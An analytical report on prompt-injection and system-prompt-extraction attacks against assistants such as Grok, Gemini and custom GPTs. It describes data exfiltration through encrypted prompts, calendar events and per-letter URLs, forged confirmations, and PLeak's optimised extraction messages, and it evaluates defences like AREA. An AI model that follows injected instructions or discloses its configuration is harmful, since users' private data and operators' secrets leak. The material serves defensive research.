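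Adversa also argues that Grok was more likely to follow the instructions because they came from code it had just run. This is plausible, but Adversa reports no experiment that separates this from the effect on the filter. It could have tested this by having Grok run a program that printed the same instructions without encryption. Adversa concedes that a weaker encoding might also have worked against some filters. It gives no success rate for Grok.

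The researchers also tried the technique on Gemini but could not steal data with it. *Grok может слить хакерам ваши чаты* (2026), a summary by the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина of an article in The Register, attributes this to Gemini's Python tool having no direct access to outside websites. That may not be the whole explanation, since in Grok the data left through the browsing tool, not through Python. The technique did jailbreak Gemini, which produced instructions for an incendiary weapon. A variant extracted Gemini's system prompt, which matched copies other researchers had published. By August the technique succeeded against Gemini much less often, and Adversa does not know whether Google had changed its filters, its model or both.

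The Grok attack works only if the victim asks Grok about a page the attacker controls, so calling it "zero-click" is generous. Security researchers normally use the term for attacks that need nothing from the victim, such as a message that infects a phone on arrival. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) suggests that an attacker would use social engineering to persuade the victim to ask about the page. That may be harder than getting someone to click a link, which was all that Reprompt required.

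Adversa reported the flaw on 3 June 2026, to xAI directly and through xAI's bounty programme on HackerOne. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and did not answer Adversa's further messages on 4 and 10 August. On 19 August, eleven weeks after the report, Adversa could still reproduce the attack. It published its account the next day but left out the working injection text. РБК-Украина reports that SpaceX, which owns xAI, declined to comment.

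The published evidence that the attack still worked in August comes from Adversa. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), a summary of an Ars Technica article, repeats that Grok was still leaking data, but neither it nor SecurityWeek describes a separate test.

xAI had received reports of this kind before. In 2024, Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* showed that hidden text in a PDF could control Grok's summary of it. It also noted that xAI had begun adding the user's name, handle and region to the text it gave the model, which made it possible to aim an injection at particular people. The researcher reported these and other problems, including ways to leak data, and answered xAI's questions for several weeks. xAI then closed all of the reports as "Informational", according to a passage quoted by Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs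 in xAI's Grok*. A vendor usually applies that label when it doesn't intend to treat a report as a security flaw.

### A retailer's search field

The case described by Rein Security is much harder to check because the company, citing legal reasons, has not named the retailer. This account comes from SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*.

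In March 2026, Rein's researchers ran the retailer's Android app in an emulator and decrypted the traffic between the app and its servers. The app had a shopping assistant chat and an ordinary search field. A classifier checked what users typed into the chat and kept the conversation to shopping. The search field had weaker checks, and Rein used it as its main route for getting instructions to the model. The Copilot safeguard had a similar gap, since it covered only the first request.

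Rein describes five stages:

1. The assistant's product comparison feature fetched text from outside websites, so an attacker could publish a page for it to read.
2. The search field let instructions through that the chat would probably have stopped.
3. The assistant disclosed parts of its internal prompt and details of its tools.
4. Rein constructed an input that it says ran code in the system behind the assistant.
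5. The app's traffic contained keys for Google Maps.

The fifth finding has little to do with prompt injection. The keys were in the mobile app's traffic, so anyone who decrypted that traffic could have found them without prompting the assistant.

The fourth finding could be the most serious in any of these cases, because an attacker who can run code on a retailer's servers may be able to reach many customers' records at once. But vendors sometimes deliberately let a model run code, as xAI does in Grok's sandbox, and running code there is not in itself a breach. SecurityInfoWatch does not describe how well the retailer had isolated the environment where code could run, or what that environment was connected to. Rein showed that hostile text could enter the system, but it accessed no user data beyond its own test session and so did not show that an attacker could extract customers' private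 data.

Rein reported its findings on 13 March and says the retailer had not fixed the problems by 16 July, when Rein published. The retailer can't dispute this publicly without identifying itself, and no outsider can repeat the tests.

Rein presents the case as evidence that companies should not rely on gateways, which are filters that inspect a model's prompts and answers. A month before publishing, the company had promoted a product that monitors agents without a gateway (Rein Security, *Rein Enables The Next Wave of Enterprise AI Agents*, 2026). It raised $25 million in October (Wheatley, *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents*, 2026). Adversa's encrypted page gives the argument some support outside Rein's own tests, because the page exploited the same weakness in filters that inspect text.

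### Which link each fix would cut

A vendor can stop a theft by removing any one of the three conditions. The calendar case is useful for comparing the options because the data left through an unusual route. Google could make several changes, two of which users can make themselves.

| Change | Condition it removes | What it leaves open or costs |
|---|---|---|
| Add invitations to the calendar only after the user responds | Attacker's text | Invitations she accepts can still contain instructions |
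| Give Gemini only event times when the question needs nothing more | Attacker's text | Questions about what a meeting is for still need the description |
| Disconnect Gemini from Calendar | Private data, and the attacker's text with it | Gemini can't answer any question about her schedule |
| Let Gemini read only the day she asked about | Most of the private data | That day's meetings remain exposed |
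| Ask her to confirm every new event | Way out | She has to read the event's full text |
| Hide events that Gemini creates from everyone else | Way out | She has to share each event herself |
| Stop Gemini from contacting outside websites | None in this case | The summary never left Google Calendar |
| Train Gemini to ignore instructions in invitations | None | The attacker can try other wording |

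Captain recommends the first change and suggests that users who are uncomfortable with Gemini's access disconnect it. Users can change both settings today. The first change causes little inconvenience, but it protects a user only from invitations she ignores. An attacker could send a believable invitation to a meeting she expects, and she would add the instructions to her calendar herself.

Hiding the events Gemini creates from everyone but the user seems the best trade-off between security and usefulness. Gemini could still read descriptions, answer questions and schedule meetings. An injection could still make it write the summary, but only the victim could read it. This would not prevent other harm, since the attacker's text could, for instance, make Gemini recommend a fake meeting link that the victim might follow.

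Confirmation may fail if the user doesn't see everything the action includes. If Gemini asked only whether to create an event called "Free time", the user might well agree. Adversa advises developers to show the complete content of an action, which in this case would include the summary of her meetings. Even then, an attacker may be able to influence the confirmation text. The Hacker News describes Lies-in-the-Loop, an attack on two coding assistants that forges their confirmation prompts so that users approve malicious code.

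A more thorough approach would split the work between two models. Adversa recommends processing untrusted content in a separate context that has no tools or credentials and returns only structured data. One model would read the invitation and return its date, start time, end time and perhaps a category from a fixed list. A second model, with access to the user's calendar and tools, would answer her without ever receiving the attacker's sentences. The design depends on keeping the returned fields narrow, because a free-text summary from the first model could carry the attacker's instructions to the second.

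It is hard to stop private data from getting out, because attackers can use many features to move it. The Hacker News mentions an attack on ChatGPT, called ZombieAgent, that supplies a ready-made web address for each letter and digit. ChatGPT spells out the stolen text by opening the matching addresses in order. No single address contains any private data, so a check for names or passwords in outgoing addresses would find nothing. The security company Praetorian extracted a system prompt by having an assistant encode it and write it into a form field. Praetorian warns that any field, log, database entry or file the assistant can write to may serve the same purpose. The Gemini attack used an event description in this way.

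The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports that Zenity, another security vendor, distinguishes between soft and hard boundaries. Soft boundaries, such as training, statistical filters and instructions to the model, are meant to discourage an unwanted action, while hard boundaries make it technically impossible. Microsoft, for example, blocked image addresses in Copilot, because a browser that loads an image also sends its address to the server hosting it. Zenity says that hard boundaries reliably stop some attacks but limit what a product can do, and that vendors often relax them under competitive pressure. Most entries in the table are hard boundaries, and nearly all of them remove something a customer might want.

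Vendors still rely heavily on soft boundaries. *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted*, the Ars Technica article on Adversa's attack, compares them to a rail on a dangerous bend that engineers should have banked properly. The comparison fits filters that look for particular wording, but nobody yet knows how to fix the underlying problem, because there is no reliable way to make a model separate instructions from data.

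### Evidence of criminal use

All four attacks are demonstrations by security companies, which, like QAwerk, have a commercial reason to publish striking results. Adversa ends its account by claiming that its own product stopped a version of the attack on a coding agent. This motive is a reason to discount words such as "zero-click" and "no limit", but less of a reason to doubt flaws that Microsoft and Google later fixed.

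The published accounts do not identify any criminal who used the four flaws or anyone who lost data through them. There is little evidence of criminal prompt injection elsewhere. According to one SecurityWeek headline, Google found that malicious prompt injection is increasing but still unsophisticated, which is consistent with attackers trying simple methods on a wide scale. Another SecurityWeek headline is about injections that trick AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments, but it does not make clear whether the payments involved real victims or a researcher's test. The clearest use outside a laboratory is still commercial. Microsoft found that companies had planted instructions favouring themselves in assistants' memories.

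The lack of known victims is weak evidence that nobody has tried these attacks. A victim of the calendar attack would have received a normal answer and had one extra event on her calendar. Reprompt's outgoing requests came from an assistant that routinely opens web pages, so they may not have looked unusual. The vendors hold the logs that could reveal such thefts, and users would have little reason to ask for them.

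## Measurements of instruction leaks across live applications

Anyone can publish an assistant on platforms such as OpenAI's GPT Store by writing a system prompt and, optionally, adding files and tools. Assistants on the same platform share an interface, so researchers can send the same requests to hundreds of them and count how many leak their instructions.

Yang and colleagues tested 200 applications on each of six platforms. The platforms were the GPT Store, Poe, Coze and those run by Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. On each platform they chose applications that varied in popularity, purpose and category. They gathered attack queries from public collections, sent each query to an application ten times and logged every answer.

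The researchers then had to decide whether an answer really contained the system prompt, which the developers don't publish. If a developer had left contact details, they asked the developer to confirm. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if at least seven of a query's ten runs produced text with the same meaning, and two researchers who reviewed the logs separately both agreed.

By these criteria, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked, or 88.7%. The rate ranged from 81.0% on one platform to 93.5% on another. Two random samples of 200 would rarely differ this much by chance, so the platforms probably differ. But Yang and colleagues replace the platforms' names with letters in these results, so readers can't tell whether the difference comes from a platform's model, its filters or the kind of application it hosts.

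### What the percentage measures

The 88.7% is a share of applications, not of attempts. The seven-run rule leaves out some applications whose prompts an attacker could get by repeating a query. If a query extracts the prompt in half of all attempts, only about 17% of ten-run tests would reach seven successes, yet someone who sent the query ten times would almost certainly obtain the prompt at least once.

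The pooled figure also weights every platform equally. Weighting platforms by number of applications would change the result, but it would still lie between 81.0% and 93.5%.

### What the leaked prompts contained

*Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) points out that researchers have studied how to extract system prompts far more than what the prompts contain. This makes Yang and colleagues' breakdown useful. It looks less alarming when expressed as a count of applications.

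| Content of the leaked prompt | Share of leaking applications | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Functional logic | 100% | 1,064 |
| Workflow details, such as tool calls and their parameters | 5.1% | 54 |
| Knowledge-base content | 4.7% | 50 |
| Developer's personal details | 2.9% | 31 |
| Access secrets | 1.6% | 17 |
| Platform's internal defence rules | 0.8% | 9 |

The last five rows add up to about 161 applications, or fewer if some appear in more than one row. At least 900 of the leaks therefore exposed the application's functional logic and nothing from the other categories.

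About 17 applications, or 1.4% of those tested, exposed an access secret. This category includes private service addresses and system identifiers as well as keys, so the number that exposed a working key may be smaller. One of these applications was the travel planner whose prompt contained a key to Amap, a mapping service. The developer cancelled the key after Yang and colleagues reported the leak, so nobody could misuse it even if the prompt still leaked.

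For the other applications, the main worry is that a competitor could copy them. In *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, Wei and Xue (2025) looked for copies among the instructions they had extracted from custom GPTs, the assistants that people build on ChatGPT. They tested 10,000 GPTs and found 12 pairs in which different builders used nearly identical instructions. Ten of the pairs were no longer available in the store. The matches don't prove that anyone stole a prompt, since both builders could have started from the same public template. The comparison could also have missed stolen instructions that had been reworded.

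### Earlier surveys of custom GPTs

*Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (Yu, Shu and colleagues, 2023) reports high leak rates as early as November 2023, the month OpenAI introduced custom GPTs. The researchers tested 216 of them and obtained the system prompt from 210 within three attempts. All 120 GPTs with the code interpreter, a tool that runs programs, leaked their prompts, as did 90 of the 96 without it. The researchers also obtained files from all 24 GPTs they tested for file leakage.

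Wei and Xue ran a much larger test between July and October 2024. They first asked 10,000 assistants directly for their instructions, and 9,515 revealed them. For the other 485, they disguised the request as a task such as translation or spell-checking, and obtained another 161 sets of instructions. Adjusting the requests by hand produced 217 more. For the last 107, they could only ask about each function and try to reconstruct the instructions from the answers.

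*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) tested for prompt leakage with one fixed request. The abstract gives a leak rate of 92.20%, but the body gives 92.90%. The paper says it analysed 14,904 assistants, but its counts for the nine categories imply that it tested about 4,650 for leakage, of which 4,318 leaked. These counts support the higher rate. The rate varied little by category, from 88.5% for image generators to 95.3% for programming assistants.

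| Survey | Assistants tested | Effort per assistant | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 216 | Up to three attempts | 97.2% |
| Wei and Xue | 10,000 | Up to ten attempts at each of two stages, then requests adjusted by hand | 98.9% |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | About 4,650 | One fixed request | 92.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,200 on six platforms | Ten runs of each query in a collection | 88.7% |

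The table does not establish that applications became safer after 2024. The GPT Store is one of the six platforms Yang and colleagues tested, so its rate in their test was at most 93.5%, below the rate Wei and Xue measured. OpenAI may have improved its models, but the tests also differed: Yang and colleagues required a query to work repeatedly, while Wei and Xue stopped at the first success. Testing the same assistants with one method every year could separate these explanations.

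### Whether an instruction not to leak helps

Yang and colleagues found that about 52% of the leaking applications they tested had a system prompt that told the model not to disclose it, and concluded that such instructions offer limited protection. The 52% figure alone is not enough to show this, because measuring the protection also requires knowing how many of the 136 applications that did not leak had the same kind of instruction. That number is unknown because outsiders could not read those prompts.

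The totals still limit how much the defensive instructions could have helped. About 553 leaking applications had one and 511 did not. On the most favourable assumption, that all 136 resistant applications had one, 80% of the defended applications leaked and so did every undefended one. If none of the resistant applications had one, every defended application leaked, along with 79% of the undefended ones. The instructions may therefore have helped somewhat or not at all.

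Unlike Yang and colleagues, Wei and Xue compare defended assistants with undefended ones. Of the 2,157 assistants they classed as defended, 77.5% leaked their instructions in response to a plain request. By subtraction, all of the other 7,843 did too. After the disguised and adjusted requests, 95% of the defended assistants had leaked.

This comparison probably makes the defences look more effective than they are. Wei and Xue never obtained the original instructions of the last 107 assistants, but their totals add up only if all 107 are counted as defended. They seem to have assumed that any assistant that resisted had a defence. Without those 107, the share of defended assistants that leaked their instructions in response to a plain request rises to about 82%.

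Wei and Xue noticed that some assistants disclosed most of their instructions but withheld the defensive part. A researcher reading such an answer would class the assistant as undefended, so both studies may have undercounted the defended assistants that leaked.

The wording of the defence seemed to matter, as the assistants that resisted plain requests tended to have longer defensive passages, with examples of forbidden requests and a fixed refusal. Even so, some assistants disclosed their instructions in response to a request that those instructions specifically listed as forbidden. Builders who write long defences may also differ from other builders in ways that affect leakage. To isolate the effect of the wording, researchers would have to add different defences to otherwise identical assistants.

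### Whether the extracted text is genuine

Yang and colleagues reported leaks directly to 368 developers. If each developer had one application in the sample, the researchers had no developer to ask about the remaining 700 or so leaks and had to rely on consistent answers. They don't say how many leaks developers confirmed.

The seven-run rule requires only that the extracted text have the same meaning each time, so its wording may differ from the original. Surveys also differ in what they count as a leak. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025), for instance, counts an attack as successful if the assistant outputs its prompt as requested, and analyses consistency separately.

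Wei and Xue's program recorded a leak whenever the answer contained the standard sentence with which OpenAI begins the instructions of every custom GPT. It could therefore have counted answers that were cut off after OpenAI's standard opening text, before the builder's own instructions. Yu and colleagues sometimes received such answers and had to ask again. Wei and Xue would probably have noticed if there had been many, because they went on to analyse the content of the instructions.

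They also ran two checks of whether the extracted instructions were authentic. For the first, they extracted the instructions of 500 assistants three times, with a different request each time. In about 80% of cases the versions were more than 90% similar. Many of the larger differences arose because one answer included OpenAI's general instructions as well as the builder's.

For the second check, they built a copy of each assistant from 50 sets of instructions obtained with adjusted requests, then asked the copies and the originals the same questions. The copies' answers scored 0.814 for similarity in meaning to the originals' answers, close to the 0.825 between two answers from the same original, so the copies were close imitations. But each copy also had the original's name and public description, which might have been enough to produce similar answers. Wei and Xue could have tested this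 by building another set of copies from the names and descriptions alone.

Researchers can measure leaks more accurately when they can check an assistant's answers against a reliable record. *When GPT Spills the Tea* (2025) asked custom GPTs for the titles of the files their builders had uploaded, and compared the answers with the titles in data that the platform sends when an assistant starts up or searches its files. The answers had an accuracy of 0.842, which fell to 0.654 for assistants without the code interpreter. These figures cover only file titles, so they can't serve as an error rate for leaked instructions, but they show that assistants give a substantial number of wrong answers about their own configuration.

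*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a consistency test can mislead. The researchers used an automated agent to question 41 commercial models and counted an extraction as successful if the answers had an average similarity of at least 0.7. All 41 models passed, although 26.8% named the wrong company as their developer. The researchers reached the models through a programming service rather than through consumer apps, which normally supply the system prompt. Some of the models may therefore have had no system prompt and may have repeated a description of themselves learned in training.

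In one case, Zheng and colleagues could compare an extracted prompt with the original, which someone had recovered from the published software of the coding assistant Claude Code. The two texts had nearly the same meaning (a similarity of 0.94) but different wording. A competitor could have used the extracted prompt to copy the assistant's behaviour, but a paraphrase would be much less useful for recovering a key, because every character has to be right.

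### Assistants that companies build themselves

The builder of a custom GPT can write a defence into the prompt but has little control over the model or the software around it. A company that runs its own assistant can also check each answer before the user sees it, so its assistant could leak its instructions less often than the applications in these surveys.

The surveys contain a little evidence about assistants made by a large company. Yu and colleagues' sample included 16 custom GPTs built by OpenAI, and at least ten of them must have leaked, because only six of the 216 assistants in the sample resisted. However, OpenAI's GPTs ran on the same platform as the others and were not comparable to an assistant built into a mail or search product. The Bing Chat and Grok cases show that such products can leak too, but not how often. Assistants whose vendors publish their system prompts would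 be a good starting point for a survey.

Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, studied another common kind of assistant, the customer-service chatbot that a business adds to its website with a ready-made plugin. They examined 17 plugins and found them on 10,417 websites. Of the 200 sites they checked, 125 had a chatbot that answered.

Kaya and colleagues measured exposure to prompt injection, not how often prompts leaked. Eight of the plugins sent the conversation history from the visitor's browser with each new question and did not check whether the visitor had changed it. A visitor could therefore forge a message from the developer. In tests, forged conversations made attempts to elicit unintended behaviour three to eight times more successful. The usual rule that a developer's instructions outrank a user's does not prevent this, because the model receives the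 visitor's text with the developer's authority.

Fifteen of the plugins could also collect text from the business's website for the chatbot to use, without separating the owner's text from other people's. A planted review could reach the invented shop's assistant this way. Kaya and colleagues found that about 13% of the online shops they audited had already exposed their chatbots to third-party text, but they did not find that an attacker had exploited this.

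### How the vendors responded

All six platforms acknowledged Yang and colleagues' reports. Alibaba and Baidu classed the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and gave bounty acknowledgements, though Yang and colleagues mention no amounts. The other four assigned no formal severity. OpenAI, for example, states in its public policy that model-safety issues do not fit well in a bug-bounty programme. The different ratings probably reflect the vendors' policies more than the seriousness of the leaks, since every platform had a leak rate above 80%. At publication, Yang and colleagues were still waiting to hear what the platforms would do to prevent further leaks.

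Many application developers who replied were surprised that users could extract a system prompt. Some removed personal information from their prompts or cancelled exposed credentials, which they could do without waiting for the platform.

Vendors have fixed conventional flaws in the same products more readily than instruction leaks. Kaya and colleagues report that the maker of the most widely used plugin made critical fixes after they disclosed their findings, although many of the other plugins remained vulnerable. Yu and colleagues found in 2023 that OpenAI's API revealed the names of uploaded files and the design of builders' plugins to anyone who sent the right request. OpenAI had blocked those requests by the time they published. But its custom GPTs still disclosed their instructions in response to plain requests when Wei and Xue tested them a year later.

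## Experiments on why models repeat their instructions and which defences help

Surveys of live applications show that most leak their system prompts, but outsiders can't read or change the originals. In laboratory experiments, researchers choose the system prompt, so they can compare each answer with the real text, then add a defence and run the same attacks again.

Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro defined prompt leaking in 2022, in experiments with GPT-3. According to *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the term meant redirecting a model from its original task to printing part or all of its prompt. Perez and Ribeiro wrote their attack messages by hand, and Hui, Yuan and colleagues later automated this step in *PLeak* (2024).

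### How PLeak finds a working message

An attacker can't see the target prompt, so he can't measure how close an attempt has come. Hui and colleagues therefore developed their messages on a stand-in. They collected other system prompts and ran them on a model whose internal calculations they could inspect. Their program starts with an arbitrary message and estimates which token replacements would make the stand-in more likely to repeat its prompts. It makes a promising replacement and continues until nothing improves. For a practice prompt of n tokens, it tries to minimise this quantity:

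loss = −(1/n) × [log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(token n)]

Each P is the probability that the model outputs the correct token, given the prompt, the attack message and the correct tokens before it. The loss is zero if the model is certain to repeat the whole prompt.

The program first targets the first few tokens of each practice prompt, then lengthens the target step by step. The opening matters most because a model continues the text it has already produced, so once an answer contains the first words of the system prompt, the rest is likely to follow. Liu followed the same order by hand when he extracted Bing Chat's system prompt.

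The attacker then sends several of these messages to the real application and keeps the text that the answers have in common, which helps to exclude passages the model invented.

Hui and colleagues recovered 68% of the system prompts exactly in a test on 50 applications hosted on Poe. Hand-written messages from earlier research recovered 20%, and methods adapted from jailbreaking recovered 18%. Yu and colleagues had a higher success rate, 97%, on custom GPTs with at most three attempts. The platforms differed, but the strict test of success on Poe probably explains part of the gap.

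### How the choice of score changes the result

Exact match counts a success only if the recovered text is identical to the original prompt. Substring match also counts an answer that contains the whole prompt among other text. Overlap scores, such as BLEU and ROUGE-L, give partial credit for shared words and word order. Researchers score similarity in meaning by converting both texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measuring how close these are. They may also have another language model rate the match, for instance from 1 to 10.

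Text-overlap scores can rate an incorrect recovery of a system prompt above a correct one. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the real prompt tells an agent to open the user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. One recovery tells the agent to refuse to do all of this, while another gives the correct instruction in different words and a different format. Out of 100, BLEU gave the refusal 59 and the correct paraphrase 3, while ROUGE-L gave them 84 and 27.

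BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual tokens, also gave the refusal a higher score, 97 to 87. Li and colleagues recommend comparing whole sentences instead, but they don't report this example's score under that method. They also search for important terms that the two prompts share, such as names of operations and constraints.

A recovered prompt can be useful even if it doesn't closely resemble the original, so Li and colleagues add two measures. Functionality is how similarly an assistant behaves when it runs on the recovered prompt instead of the original. Adversarial utility is how much a later attack's success rate rises when the attacker has the recovered prompt. If a planted review worked on the invented shop's assistant in 30% of attempts, and in 45% once the attacker had the recovered prompt, the adversarial utility would be 15 percentage points. Adversarial utility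 comes closest to what a vendor needs to know when deciding whether a leak is a security flaw.

Li and colleagues tried an existing attack on 150 prompts, from simple personas of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of more than 4,000. Every similarity score fell as the prompts became longer and more structured. Scores also fell when the application showed only its final answer and hid the model's reasoning and tool requests. But complexity may not protect a prompt for long, because they also built an attack that first recovers the prompt's outline and then fills in each part. It outperformed earlier methods on both chatbots and agents.

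### Seven defences on one benchmark

Yang and colleagues built a test set called LeakBench to compare defences under the same conditions. It contains 50 system prompts from public collections and 200 attack messages for each of three open models, Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Some messages come from online security communities. Others use hand-written methods from earlier research, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions or pretending its task is complete. The rest are optimised messages from PLeak.

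LeakBench also includes about 5,000 ordinary questions, because a defence could prevent every leak by making the assistant refuse everything. GPT-4.1 gave ratings from 1 to 10 for how much of the prompt each attack revealed, how good the answers to ordinary questions were, and how closely those answers matched the undefended assistant's. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Defence | Method | Leakage (lower is better) | Answer quality | Match with undefended answers |
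|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Insertion | Puts unrelated tokens around the prompt | 6.02 | 7.13 | 6.88 |
| Repeated Prefix | Puts a long, meaningless repetition before the prompt | 5.63 | 7.42 | 7.03 |
| Fake Prompt | Adds a decoy instruction for attackers to extract | 6.20 | 7.21 | 6.59 |
| Only Local Lookup | Tells the model to refer only to short passages | 7.09 | 7.59 | 6.66 |
| PromptKeeper | Tests whether an answer looks like a leak and, if so, generates another | 5.85 | 5.57 | 5.82 |
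| PromptObfuscation | Replaces the prompt with trained vectors that people can't read | 1.12 | 5.34 | 5.16 |
| SysVec | Adds trained vectors inside the model in place of the prompt | 1.11 | 4.36 | 5.58 |

The four defences that only add text left the assistant useful but allowed a lot of leakage. Yang and colleagues' main comparison has no leakage score for an undefended assistant, so it ranks the defences without showing how much these four reduced leakage.

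PromptObfuscation and SysVec reduced leakage almost to the minimum because the model no longer receives a readable prompt to repeat, but the model's answers were worse. Both methods learn a replacement for the prompt from a limited set of example questions and answers. These examples may not cover every rule in the prompt, so the shop's assistant might stay friendly but start recommending kettles that are out of stock.

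PromptKeeper's leakage score was about 2.5 on Llama-2 and Mistral but 5.85 on Llama-3.1. To detect leaks, PromptKeeper calculates how probable an answer is under the model and compares this with typical values for harmless answers. Answers to open-ended questions vary widely, so it often misclassified harmless ones as leaks and replaced them.

Tools that detect prompt injection may miss attempts to extract a prompt. DataSentinel, a detector trained on injections, flagged only 38.3% of LeakBench's attack messages. It looks for text meant to divert the model to another task, whereas many extraction attempts are polite requests to repeat or analyse what came before.

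### Attention drift

In LeakBench and in live applications, models often reveal prompts that include an explicit instruction not to reveal them. Yang and colleagues looked for the reason in attention, the part of a model that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one.

Each token in the input has two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The position where the model is generating the next token has a third list, called the query, which has nothing to do with the user's query. The model combines them as follows:

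Attention(q, K, V) = softmax(qKᵀ / √d) V

Here q is the query, K and V contain the keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of a key. The calculation has three steps:

1. The model multiplies the query by each key and divides by √d, which gives every token a score. A high score means that the token's key fits the query well.
2. The softmax function raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The scores become positive weights that add up to 1.
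3. The model adds up the values, multiplying each by its weight.

Suppose the weight is divided between only two tokens, one from an instruction to keep the prompt secret and one from an attacker's message. If both have a score of 2, each receives a weight of e² / (e² + e²) = 0.50. If the score of the attacker's token rises to 4, its weight becomes e⁴ / (e⁴ + e²) = 0.88. The defensive token's weight falls to 0.12, a loss of about three-quarters, even though its own score is still 2. This example only illustrates the mechanism. A real model handles many more tokens and repeats the calculation many times in each layer.

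To see whether something similar happens in real attacks, Yang and colleagues combined 10 system prompts, 100 defensive instructions and 200 attack messages, giving 200,000 cases for each model. They measured the average attention on the tokens of the defensive instruction and the attack message, then calculated the defensive instruction's share of the sum. This share tended to be lower in successful attacks than in failed ones, and the difference was already visible at the first token of the answer. Yang and colleagues use the term "attention drift" for this shift towards the attack message.

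Yang and colleagues also traced where in the calculation the difference appeared. The model's internal representations of the two groups of tokens were about equally strong, and their keys differed only slightly, but their scores showed a clear gap, which softmax widened. They suggest that the query reflects the answer the model is about to give to the latest message, so that message's tokens match it best.

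Their figures suggest a smaller effect than the two-token example. They derive an approximate formula for how much attention the attack message receives for each unit that goes to the defensive instruction. It uses only tokens with scores of zero or more:

attention ratio ≈ e^(difference in average score) × (ratio of the numbers of such tokens)

In successful attacks on Llama-3.1, about 3.6% of the attacker's tokens had such scores, with an average of 0.727. The figures for the defensive instruction were 3.3% and 0.631. If both texts were equally long, the attacker's text would get about 1.2 times as much attention as the defensive instruction, which would keep 46% of their combined attention. The same calculation for Mistral gives 38%. A few tokens with very high scores could cause a larger shift, which these averages would not show.

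Yang and colleagues describe attention drift as a root cause of leakage, but their measurements show only an association. Something earlier in the model, such as the role confusion that Ye and colleagues linked to successful injections, could cause both the drift and the leakage. A stronger experiment would change the attention weights directly, without changing the text, and check whether the leakage changed.

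### AREA

Yang and colleagues used the idea of attention drift to design a defence called AREA, short for attention re-anchoring. It keeps the readable system prompt and adds eight trained vectors after the defensive instruction. The vectors take the place of tokens but don't correspond to words. Training leaves the model itself unchanged and adjusts the vectors towards three goals:

- On ordinary questions, the first token of the answer should give more attention to the defensive instruction than to the user's message.
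- On attacks, the assistant should give a fixed refusal that the defensive instruction specifies.
- On ordinary questions, the model's probabilities for each next token should stay close to those of the undefended assistant.

Yang and colleagues measured a leakage score of 1.40 with AREA on Llama-3.1, compared with 6.14 for a defensive instruction alone. Answer quality fell only from 7.64 to 7.13. SysVec leaked slightly less, at 1.11, but its answer quality was 4.36. AREA also had the best combined score on the other two models and on larger models with up to 72 billion parameters. The combined score weights secrecy and usefulness equally, so a company that cared mainly about secrecy could reasonably choose SysVec.

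When Yang and colleagues removed the attention goal from the training, AREA leaked more. Sometimes the model refused at first, then followed the attacker's instructions later in the same answer. This result is the best evidence that attention matters, but it is indirect because the added vectors can affect the model in other ways. Removing the refusal goal weakened the defence slightly more than removing the attention goal did.

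AREA's main practical limit is that it needs access to the model's internals, which small developers who send text to another company's model usually don't have. To train the vectors, a company needs to see the model's internal calculations, and it then has to insert the vectors where the model normally receives its tokens. A platform that runs its own model can do both. Each new system prompt also needs its own training, which took about nine minutes on a high-end graphics processor.

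*PSM* (2025) proposes that developers without this access add a short piece of ordinary text, called a shield, to the end of the system prompt. A program repeatedly revises the shield and tests it by querying the model.

### Attacks designed to defeat AREA

A defence that works against old attacks can fail once attackers know how it works. Yang and colleagues tested whether this happens to AREA on Llama-3.1. They wrote messages that closely resembled the defensive instruction, placed long harmless passages before the request, asked for the prompt in encoded form, or told the model not to begin with its usual refusal. Average leakage stayed between 1.00 and 1.34 with AREA, compared with 6.09 to 7.54 without a defence.

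In another test, GPT-4.1 revised attack messages over 100 rounds, writing five new messages in each. A real attacker doesn't know the hidden prompt and has to judge from the answers which message worked best. Under the same limits, leakage with AREA rose slightly but stayed well below the undefended level.

Yang and colleagues then used the real prompt to pick out the most successful of the same messages. The answers' similarity in meaning to the prompt reached about 0.67, nearly the 0.68 they had measured when a defensive instruction was the only protection against LeakBench's ordinary attacks. Most of these answers paraphrased the prompt or described it in general terms, which could still be enough for a competitor. What Yang and colleagues call an upper bound applies only to the messages they generated, and a better attack program might find stronger ones.

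Giving less weight to AREA's third goal, which is to preserve normal answers, restored much of the protection. A company would have to choose this weight without knowing how persistent its attackers will be.

### Output filters and AdvGuard

An output filter compares each answer with the system prompt and removes or blocks text that matches. An ordinary developer can build one without access to the model. Hui and colleagues got around such filters by having the model change the prompt in a reversible way, such as reordering its words. The filter found no match, and they then restored the original.

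Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested a filter against PLeak on four models in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*. Without a defence, PLeak recovered between 73% and 95% of prompts exactly. The filter reduced this to between 1% and 11%, but the recovered text still had a similarity in meaning of 0.41 to 0.61, so an attacker could have learned a good deal about the prompts.

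Filters of this kind examine only one answer at a time, although an attacker can learn from several. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which attacking over more than one turn raised the success rate from 17.7% to 86.2%. AdvGuard, a defence that Nayan and colleagues published in October 2026, looks for patterns across a user's messages before they reach the model.

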